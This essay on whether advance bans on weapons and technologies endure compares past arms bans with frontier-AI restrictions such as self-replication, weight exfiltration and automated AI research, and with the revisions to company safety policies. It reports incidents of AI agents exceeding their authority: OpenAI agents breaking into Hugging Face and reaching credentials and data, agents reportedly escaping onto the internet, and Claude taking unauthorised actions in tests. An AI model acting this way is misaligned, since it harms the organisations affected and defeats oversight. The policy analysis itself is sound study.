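None of these works estimates how often an advance ban on a weapon survives the weapon's arrival.

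### Did the bans last only because the weapons were useless?

The most common objection to calling any of these bans a success is that governments give up only weapons they do not need. M. W. Royse, a historian of aerial bombing, wrote in 1928 that rules restrict a weapon "in inverse proportion, more or less, to its effectiveness" (quoted in Price's 1995 article). The balloon declaration and the laser protocol both fit this claim well. The countries with airships abandoned the balloon declaration as soon as airships could carry bombs.

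Mattox makes a similar case about gas. The wind can blow it back, masks and suits protect against it, and it is dangerous to store and move, so the great powers may have decided that it was more trouble than it was worth. The history of radiological weapons, which would spread radioactive dust, also supports the objection. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up plans for them, even though an attempt to ban them by treaty failed.

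Price replies that a weapon's usefulness is not fixed. Most new weapons have serious drawbacks, and armies make them useful by improving them and learning where they work. He thinks the taboo interrupted this process for gas. A weapon may look useless today because a ban kept armies from improving it. Dourado makes the same argument about supersonic aircraft. The small budgets for gas before the Second World War support Price's view, although officers who doubted the weapon would have spent little on it anyway.

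Some governments also appear to have given up gas while they thought it useful. During the Second World War, the American general Alden Waitt called gas "the most promising of all weapons" against Japanese soldiers in caves. The United States lost many men attacking such positions but did not use it. In the 1920s, American officials had supported a ban while recognising that their country would lose a material advantage. However, the Senate's refusal to ratify the Geneva Protocol suggests that this support was partly for show.

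Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample, because their power is not in doubt. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep them and forbade them to the other members. For a country that had never built a bomb, the treaty banned the weapon in advance. By Maas's count, governments have considered or started between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

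That restraint had a lot of support. Inspectors check civilian reactors, the United States promised to defend many allies who might otherwise have armed themselves, and treaty members can get help with nuclear power. The strongest countries also wanted the rule because it limited their rivals and let them keep their own weapons. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. Royse's rule therefore seems to apply best to weapons that great powers would have to give up themselves. Most smaller countries have done without a very useful weapon for decades. North Korea, which had few allies to lose, announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

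## Which restricted AI capabilities have buyers

Proposals to restrict frontier AI in advance often list autonomous replication, weight exfiltration and automated AI research together, but demand for them varies widely. AI companies already use AI for much of their research and compete on how fast it lets them improve their models. Hardly anyone would pay for a model that copies itself without permission. No company wants its weights stolen, but guarding them is expensive. Armies gave up blinding lasers easily because they lost little by it. For the same reason, AI companies will probably accept a ban on unauthorized self-replication much more readily than limits on automated research.

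### Copies that nobody approved

RepliBench, a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute published in April 2025, measures the skills a model would need to replicate autonomously. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families and cover four areas: getting money and computing power, copying model weights out of a protected system, starting a working copy on another machine, and keeping that copy running for a long time.

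No model could do all of this in April 2025. Models could rent computers through cloud companies' websites, but they struggled to pass the identity checks that firms run on new customers and to set up copies that would last. UK AISI reported that the best model scored above 50 per cent on 15 of the 20 task families, and on nine when given the hardest versions of the tasks.

The scoring was generous, because a model got credit if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a model that succeeds in 7 per cent of them will get credit about 52 per cent of the time. Replication would also require every stage to work. A model with a 60 per cent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only about 13 per cent of the time.

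The latest known self-replication scores, in UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, come from the third quarter of 2025. The five best models were good at obtaining money and computing power but still weak at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to the machines. UK AISI cautions that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate itself in the real world, or that it would try to without being told.

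These scores are more than a year old. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the length of task that models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months. If that pace has held, the best models can now handle tasks more than ten times as long as they could then. They would probably do much better on RepliBench, though no published score confirms it.

Customers already pay for products that come close to replication. Companies sell agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on a computer. Some agents work unattended for hours, rent servers or hand parts of a job to other agents. The customer starts the job, pays for the computers and can stop the job. In autonomous replication, nobody approves the copies, and it is hard to see why a customer would pay for that. The owner would have to pay for the copies' servers and might be sued over what the copies did.

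A few cryptocurrency projects have advertised products closer to self-replicating AI. Spore.fun, launched in late 2024, promoted agents that issued digital tokens to earn money and could produce offspring if they succeeded. In February 2026 Conway Research released Automaton, software it promoted as able to cover its own costs and replicate without a human. These projects copied an agent's program and instructions but relied on existing language models, so no frontier model copied its own weights. Their audience seems to have been mostly hobbyists and speculators. No major AI company is known to market self-replicating agents.

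Whoever started these agents knew they might multiply, so it is debatable whether the copies were unapproved. The same question could arise in ordinary business, where a customer who finds it tedious to approve each new agent might authorise as many as a job needs within a budget of $10,000. If a ban on autonomous replication comes under commercial pressure, the argument will probably be about what counts as approval. A ban covering any agent that starts another would meet opposition at once, much as scientists with no interest in cloning babies opposed Michigan's broad cloning law.

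### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and blamed an autonomous agent system. On 21 July, OpenAI acknowledged that its models were involved. It called the break-in "an unprecedented cyber incident", as quoted in Cyber Daily's *OpenAI addresses AI agent-driven Hugging Face cyber incident* (2026).

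Hugging Face published a 23-page report later that month, with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) summarises the findings. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July. The agents had reached internal credentials, a database, some source code and five customer datasets that appeared to be related to benchmark material. Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in any software it had shipped, but Dubach warns that the agents may still have been able to make changes and may have reached other material. OpenAI identified the models as GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype.

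Nothing on this list amounts to autonomous replication or stealing a frontier model's weights. But the agents were active in another company's systems for days, which is another reason to think the 2025 scores understate what agents can now do.

OpenAI and its customers want agents that can work for a long time with little supervision. The break-in at Hugging Face was a side effect of using such agents, not something anyone wanted to buy. Many people would therefore oppose a rule against unsupervised agents, though almost no one would oppose a rule against such break-ins.

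Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited AI systems escaping control when they announced a bill to ban superintelligent AI. They said that more than 1,000 OpenAI agents had gotten onto the internet and that the company took nearly two weeks to discover it (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, September 2026). They did not name Hugging Face but were apparently referring to the same incident.

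### Weight exfiltration and the price of security

A rule against exfiltrating model weights mainly protects the company it binds. Stealing weights is already illegal, so a new rule helps only if it makes developers guard their weights better, including against their own models. Developers already want good security, but only until more of it would cost them more than it saves.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND Corporation report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, sets out five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professional criminals looking for easy targets, and level 3 organised crime groups and disloyal employees. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the most capable states. Level 5 should stop those states even when stealing the weights is one of their top priorities. The report identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary of the same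 title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

Developers are probably well short of the top level. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, put most of them at level 2 or 3, although that estimate may be out of date. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

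One company would struggle to reach level 5 alone because the attackers may have expertise "years ahead of the public state of the art" (*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, 2026). A company cannot easily test its defences against methods it has never heard of, but an intelligence agency may know about them. Spending more money late also doesn't help much, because a data centre's security has to be designed before construction starts. The standard therefore begins with facilities, hardware and staff, lists 43 security measures for them, and aims for level 5 by 2028 or 2029. The forum post estimated that level 5 could take five years of research and would probably need government help. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach it.

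Even a company that could reach level 5 might not want to pay for it. To use invented numbers, suppose the theft of a model would cost its developer $2 billion in lost business and cost everyone else $20 billion through misuse. If better security cut the chance of theft from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, it would be worth 0.15 × $2 billion, or $300 million, to the developer, but 0.15 × $22 billion, or $3.3 billion, to society as a whole. If that security costs $1 billion, the developer won't buy it unless someone forces it to. This gap between private and public benefit is a standard argument for regulating security.

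Companies facing a weight security rule will therefore ask for cheaper standards, later deadlines and exceptions for researchers who need quick access. Some companies would defend the rule. Firms like Irregular sell the expertise that developers would need, and a developer that had already paid for a secure data centre would want its rivals to have to build one, as Coate and Morris's model of adaptation predicts.

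Protecting the weights would still leave a developer's methods exposed. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the security levels to the techniques that make models better and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An employee can reveal some of these techniques in a short conversation. A rule on weights therefore covers the part that is easier to secure, because weights are stored in a file.

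The question is moot for models with open weights, because the developer has already published the weights and so they can't be stolen. Customers like being able to run these models on their own machines and adapt them. An agent running on such a model could copy itself without taking weights from a protected system, so strong security at the leading companies would not prevent every kind of autonomous replication.

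### Automated AI research is already in use

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how much of its own work AI does. The table combines figures from *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September), and the company's October securities filing.

| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier figure | Later figure |
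|---|---|---|
| Share of new code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80 per cent (May 2026), over 90 per cent (September 2026) |
| Code added per engineer per day, compared with 2024 | 8 times (second quarter of 2026) | Over 45 times (third quarter of 2026) |
| Share of AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1 per cent (February 2026) | 26 per cent (August 2026) |
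| How often a model chose a better next step than a researcher had | 51 per cent (November 2025) | 64 per cent (April 2026) |

Anthropic concedes that the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The jump from 8 to 45 in a single quarter is another reason not to treat lines of code as a direct measure of productivity, since nothing else suggests that research sped up fivefold in three months. The 26 per cent figure depends on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. The last row covers only 129 moments at which researchers had taken a wrong turn, so it does not show that Claude's judgement is better than theirs in general.

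Lines of code may still be some indication of research output. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view, calculated that an eightfold rise in lines of code would imply that coding agents had at least doubled researchers' total output, if the code was as good as before. In March, the median estimate among 130 members of Anthropic's research teams was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower.

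In one Anthropic experiment, Claude agents did AI research for about $22.50 an hour in computing. They worked on whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and each method was scored by the share of a performance gap it closed. Two people closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. Humans had chosen the problem and designed the scoring, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Still, a company that pays its researchers far more than $22.50 an hour has an obvious reason to buy more automated research.

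### METR's estimate of the speed-up

The most detailed outside check on such figures is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

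METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number, to compare how fast Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones, improved before and after October 2025. The models improved 1.9 times as fast after that date (95 per cent confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8).

The estimate depends on the method. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. The benchmarks are also mostly tasks with clear answers, so the speed-up may not extend to messier work.

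METR tentatively judges that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training is not the explanation, but thinks that other factors probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome evidence of fast progress, but a high estimate was also awkward for the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that they had already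 crossed an early warning threshold.

If AI did double the pace, it must have increased researchers' output by much more than a factor of two, as Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better methods and more computing power for training. If only the methods improve faster, they must improve roughly two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, progress rises with the square root of the work, so researchers must get four to nine times as much done. Cotra raises this to about ten because easy discoveries run out sooner when research speeds up. Anthropic's staff informally report a factor of about twelve. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, calls the estimate very uncertain.

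Karthik Tadepalli disputes AI's share of the credit. A company whose researchers can suddenly test more ideas has good reason to buy more computing power for experiments, which speeds up progress too. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress is proportional to

(research work)^0.55 × (computing power for experiments)^0.45

A company that increased only its research work would need about 3.5 times as much to double progress. If it also doubled its computing power for experiments, it would need only twice as much research work. Allowing for this, Tadepalli estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration.

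In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models trained to reason step by step, and AI agents were then too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps the same training method produced its gains later at Anthropic. This would fit the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers combined, and METR accepts that factors other than AI help probably mattered at the start. METR's case that AI now sustains the faster pace relies on the withheld evidence, so outsiders cannot settle the dispute.

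*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, notes that public evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies. A rule that took effect once automation sped up AI research by a certain amount would therefore depend on data held by the companies it restricts.

These objections do not cast doubt on the demand. Even if AI accounts for only a third of Anthropic's acceleration, any company that stopped using AI for research while its rivals continued would lose ground to them. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly urged the industry to slow down, while METR was finding that his company had sped up. Outside customers add to the demand because banks and shops write their own software with much the same coding agents that help with AI research. A ban would therefore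 have to distinguish users by what they were working on.

Automated AI research is already in use, so a ban passed now would resemble San Diego's decision to switch off its license plate readers. However, AI companies depend on automated research far more than San Diego's police depended on the plate readers.

AI that designs and builds its successor without human direction could still be banned in advance. Anthropic said in June that this had not happened yet, but there may be little time left to pass a ban. METR saw nothing that would clearly stop the acceleration from continuing over the next year. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolates from Anthropic's figures to near-full automation of the company's research by the end of 2027 if the trend continues. The remaining work, choosing which problems matter, may be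 the hardest to automate.

| Capability | State in late 2026 | Who would pay for it | Nearest lawful product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication | Models had many of the separate skills in 2025, and nobody has publicly demonstrated the whole process in a frontier model | Almost nobody, apart from some cryptocurrency projects | Agents that start other agents or rent servers with the customer's approval |
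| Weight exfiltration | Possible, since most developers are probably well below level 5 | Thieves and rival states, but no developer | Open-weight models |
| AI research under human direction | In daily use | Every frontier developer | The same coding agents, sold to any business |
| AI that builds its successor without human direction | Not yet achieved | Probably the same developers | Research agents that people supervise |

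## What AI companies promised in advance and later changed

AI companies have set rules for themselves in advance, including rules about the automated research they now depend on. These rules are a good test of how long such promises last, because the companies publish many of their test results for new models, and outsiders can often tell to within a few months when a capability arrived. That is rarely possible for a technology that a city has banned. But the company that wrote the rule also judges whether a model has reached the rule's threshold, and it can rewrite the rule without anyone else's permission.

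### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The company promised, for example, to test whether new models could give people substantial help in making a biological weapon. Any model that could do so would need specified safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers and better protection against theft of the weights. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause until they were.

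The commitment resembles an advance prohibition because the company must pause until it has the safeguards in place. Without the pause, the company could keep selling the model while it worked on the safeguards.

Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of 2023, and ASL-3 was a stricter set for more capable ones. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it did not know what models several generations away would require. Collingridge would probably have approved of leaving them open, but it meant Anthropic had promised to pause until it met standards that nobody had written yet.

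In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped that staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model, that rivals would copy the policy, and that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would help persuade governments and other companies to act. The hope about rivals largely came true, since eleven other companies have adopted similar frameworks.

### What Anthropic promised, and the safeguards it kept

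Anthropic publicly promised "not to train or deploy models" that could cause a catastrophe unless it had adequate safeguards. Williams and Freund quote this promise in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment published by GovAI, a British AI policy research organisation. They also point out that the 2023 version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. The second version, from October 2024, had a much broader exception. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, though Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

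The 2023 policy also had a threshold for autonomous replication. A model that succeeded on half of a set of tasks related to surviving and spreading without human help would need ASL-3 safeguards. In October 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint", which led to further tests but no longer automatically required stricter safeguards. The new version added a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic split in two in March 2025. A model would reach the lower one if it could do the whole job of a junior remote researcher at Anthropic. It would reach the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate AI progress, and it would then need security against theft by states.

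In its online change log, Anthropic (2026) admitted some lapses in that first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, replaced the autonomy tasks without first amending the policy, and left out some standard techniques for getting a model to perform at its best. The policy also required a safety margin large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale, but some tests could not establish one. Anthropic judged that none of this had created much risk. It responded to the late tests by lengthening the interval between rounds from three months to six. For the missing margin, it noted that such predictions were not yet possible. These changes were reasonable, but each adjusted the rule to what the company was already doing.

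The policy's first real test came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with the stricter ASL-3 safeguards. The company applied them as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, though it had not established this. The safeguards, which it has kept since, include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic had announced the threshold about twenty months earlier, and it did roughly what it had promised.

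Anthropic did narrow one part of the promise on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, by amending a footnote to the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had already excluded highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders. This mattered because employees with wide access are among the people more likely to steal model weights. The change may have been an honest admission of what the company could defend against, but Anthropic made it when the standard was about to take effect.

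### The rewrite of February 2026

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic announced that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet replace an entry-level researcher. It added that this ability was getting harder to rule out and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". If a model crossed that threshold, Anthropic's policy required it to write an "affirmative case" identifying the main risks of the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had dealt with them.

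Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy replaced that threshold with roughly the old higher one, which applied to a model that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Anthropic no longer promised an affirmative case, although it recommended that the whole industry make a similar argument. It had also begun publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its models, which cover some of the same material.

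The bigger change was that version 3.0 dropped the language implying that Anthropic would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. The new version separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every developer should do. Its own commitments included keeping ASL-3 safeguards and publishing regular reports on risk. Security strong enough to stop most state-run theft, level 4 on RAND's scale, became a recommendation to the industry. In April the company added a sentence clarifying that it could still pause whenever it thought fit, but this did not commit it to doing so.

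Anthropic gave several reasons for the change. Its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could not argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. A long trial in a real laboratory was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it ended. Governments had moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. A single company might also be unable to reach the highest levels of security without a government's help.

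The main argument for dropping a commitment to pause is about rivals. If a careful developer stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the one that stopped loses its influence and its ability to study the most capable models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Ambiguity alone does not justify dropping the commitment, because Anthropic had already shown how to handle it in May 2025, when it assumed the worst and applied the safeguards. Slow governments don't justify it either, since a voluntary policy is most useful when there is no law.

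No model had required a pause when Anthropic changed the rule. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, says the situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. The pause commitment lasted about two and a half years, and nobody knows whether Anthropic would have kept it if a model had required a pause.

### Was it a broken promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Someone might have joined the company, or defended it in public, because it had promised to stop if it could not proceed safely.

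Holden Karnofsky, who had explained if-then commitments for the Carnegie Endowment in 2024, led Anthropic's work on version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, written in a personal capacity, he replies that the company could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was making commitments it could not later drop.

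Karnofsky is right about what the text says, but people read it the way Mowshowitz describes. Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct people who believed the promise to pause was binding. Both had already thought the company was unlikely to pause, so losing the promise troubled them less than it troubled others. But they worry that a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while defending a release will not convince people of the danger as a pause would have.

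Their most useful point is that a company has a reason not to declare that it has crossed a threshold if doing so would force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or stop work. Under the old policy, Anthropic could have paused and fallen behind, or invoked the escape clause, which would have tempted it to argue that its model added little to the risk rivals were already creating. They thought openly dropping the commitment was better than either, but they would have liked more binding promises that place little burden on a company, such as a minimum budget for safety work or a board vote before the release of any model above a certain level.

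Whether one agrees depends on how likely the pause was. Even a promise with a 5 per cent chance of being kept might be worth having if it made a company build safeguards sooner to avoid choosing between pausing and breaking its promise. Anthropic credits the old policy with speeding up its work on the ASL-3 filters.

### What happened when Anthropic met the AI research threshold

Under the July 2026 policy, either of two conditions meets the threshold for automated AI research. The first is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase and further acceleration likely.

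Doubling the pace of progress is a demanding standard because gains multiply. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of methods each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Two such years bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if a single year brings an 81-fold gain, not an 18-fold one. The baseline is the fastest pace the company sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Making researchers twice as productive would usually not be enough to double progress.

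Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it approached this point, so its filings to investors record the change. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares their wording. In the filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress.

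Anthropic had published a report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, the day before, and judged that the model had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because a company can expect a doubling from models it has not finished. But outsiders cannot check that expectation, because the filing does not name the future models or give the size of the acceleration, and Anthropic had kept its forecasts out of METR's published assessment.

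METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report shows that the judgement was close. The public version of the report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and according to Zinner, METR calculated from the private version that the factor was 1.97. METR thought an earlier crossing was plausible, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against it.

Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. The policy commits the company to ambitious security research and to an "eyes on everything" system that logs all critical AI development and uses AI to search the logs for threats, including misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic must also test its models' alignment systematically, have an outside expert review its reports, and become better at finding ways around its own filters than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It met that last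 goal in October, almost three months ahead of schedule, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

The recommendations to the industry for the same threshold are much stricter, including security at about RAND's level 4 and controls that even the chief executive could not get around. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Under the 2025 version, a model that caused a comparable acceleration would have required security against attacks by states. Without that security, the company would have had to pause or use the escape clause. The comparison is not exact, because the older threshold depended on what a particular model could do, while the new one can depend on a forecast.

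### A delay that no rule required

On 30 November, twenty days after declaring the threshold met, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining, the first and largest stage, would begin in January instead of November. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, reports that the delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no particular incident prompted it. Amodei said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic had also held back the general release of new advanced models.

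A six-week pause matters in this industry because, as Amodei points out, leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 people, some of them senior, from building models to safety and security work (Nolan, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, 2026). It had already taken similar steps on a smaller scale. After Claude took unauthorised actions during tests in the summer, Anthropic paused some training and reassigned whole teams, which had to meet set security criteria before returning to their old jobs (Axios, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

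In November, Anthropic held back a model while it strengthened its safeguards, much like the pause it had stopped promising. Under the old policy, a written standard would have determined when training could resume, but now Amodei and his colleagues decide.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would impose a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, on every developer. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposes that once models begin to improve themselves, six more generations of Claude would be enough to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six of 60 to 90 days would add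 between twelve and eighteen months.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but it asks for legislation that would block the training or deployment of models above certain thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. This is close to the if-then commitment of 2023, except that it would bind Amodei's competitors too. Williams and Freund had complained in March that a company that blames rivals for its weaker promises ought to press harder for regulation, and by November the company was doing so.

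### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, about three months after Anthropic's policy. The framework rated models from low to critical in four areas, including autonomy. A model would be rated critical for autonomy if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with little human direction, copy itself out of OpenAI's systems, or carry out AI research on its own. OpenAI said it would not release a model still rated high after safeguards, or continue developing one still rated critical.

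A new version in April 2025 split up the autonomy category. OpenAI would continue to formally track three areas: AI self-improvement, cybersecurity, and biological and chemical weapons. It moved autonomous replication to a list of "research categories", for which it would develop tests and monitor progress but had set no thresholds that triggered safeguards. It said the risks on this list did not yet meet its criteria for tracking, which included being plausible, measurable and severe.

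In the 2025 version, OpenAI still promised to stop developing any model that reached the critical level until the company had specified adequate safeguards. For self-improvement, one way to reach that level was to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. Anthropic's threshold is only a doubling of the pace, so OpenAI has promised a stronger response to a much more distant event.

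OpenAI also added a clause under which it might relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had changed, say publicly what it was doing and keep its protections stronger than the rival's. Anthropic had put a similar clause in a footnote six months earlier. OpenAI's was easier to find, so readers were less likely to mistake the framework for an unconditional promise.

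In August 2026, OpenAI found that its upcoming model, Astra, posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company introduced new safety practices, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it had always promised to act if capabilities advanced faster than safety. OpenAI later released the model. The word "potentially" mattered because a definite finding of critical capability would have called for a halt under the 2025 wording. Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty about biological weapons, and both companies responded by adding safeguards and proceeding.

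That month Anthropic said its most capable models did not need a pause as long as it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. The two companies had seemed further apart in June, when Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. OpenAI wanted democratic governments, rather than any single company, to decide the pace (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

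### Google DeepMind and the military bans

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, with "critical capability levels" in four areas, including autonomy. A model would reach the autonomy level if it could acquire resources and use them to run more copies of itself on rented computers. In February 2025, Google DeepMind removed autonomy as a separate area and added levels for a model's ability to use reasoning to evade human oversight. In September 2025, it added a level for harmful manipulation and gave more attention to the risks of using advanced models inside the company, where they could speed up AI research before their release.

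Google DeepMind had less to retract than Anthropic because it had promised less. Its 2025 framework recommends security levels for the whole field and warns that whether the company adopts them may depend on whether other developers do. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested, like Amodei, that no company can slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor.

Companies have also dropped outright bans on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from its list of forbidden uses, while still forbidding customers to develop weapons, and by the end of the year it was working with the defence company Anduril on systems to stop hostile drones. In 2018, after staff protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It removed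 that promise in February 2025, citing global competition over AI. In both cases the military, a customer with a very large budget, had become interested. By contrast, in February 2026, the same month that it dropped its pause commitment, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the government ordered its agencies to stop using the company's products.

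### Commerce or learning?

Companies usually attribute these changes to experience. They wrote the first policies when models could do little more than chat, and some of the rules turned out to be vague, unmeasurable or impossible to follow. Critics suspect that the companies changed their promises mainly because keeping them would have hurt their business. In Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a technology blogger makes this argument bluntly.

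If companies changed their promises because they had learned more, they should have tightened rules about as often as they loosened them, and the changes should have followed new evidence. If they changed them for commercial reasons, they should have kept the promises that cost them little money and loosened the expensive ones shortly before those would have restricted them.

| Promise | How close it was to binding | Likely cost of keeping it | Result |
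|---|---|---|---|
| ASL-3 filters against weapons misuse (Anthropic) | In force from May 2025 | Moderate | Kept |
| Protecting weights from sophisticated insiders (Anthropic) | Eight days away | High | Dropped in May 2025 |
| Affirmative case once AI could replace a junior researcher (Anthropic) | Hard to rule out | Low, unless the case was hard to make | Dropped in February 2026 |
| Security against theft by states (Anthropic) | Probably less than a year away | Very high | Became a recommendation in February 2026 |
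| Thresholds for autonomous replication (all three companies) | Not close | Low at first | Weakened or removed between October 2024 and April 2025 |

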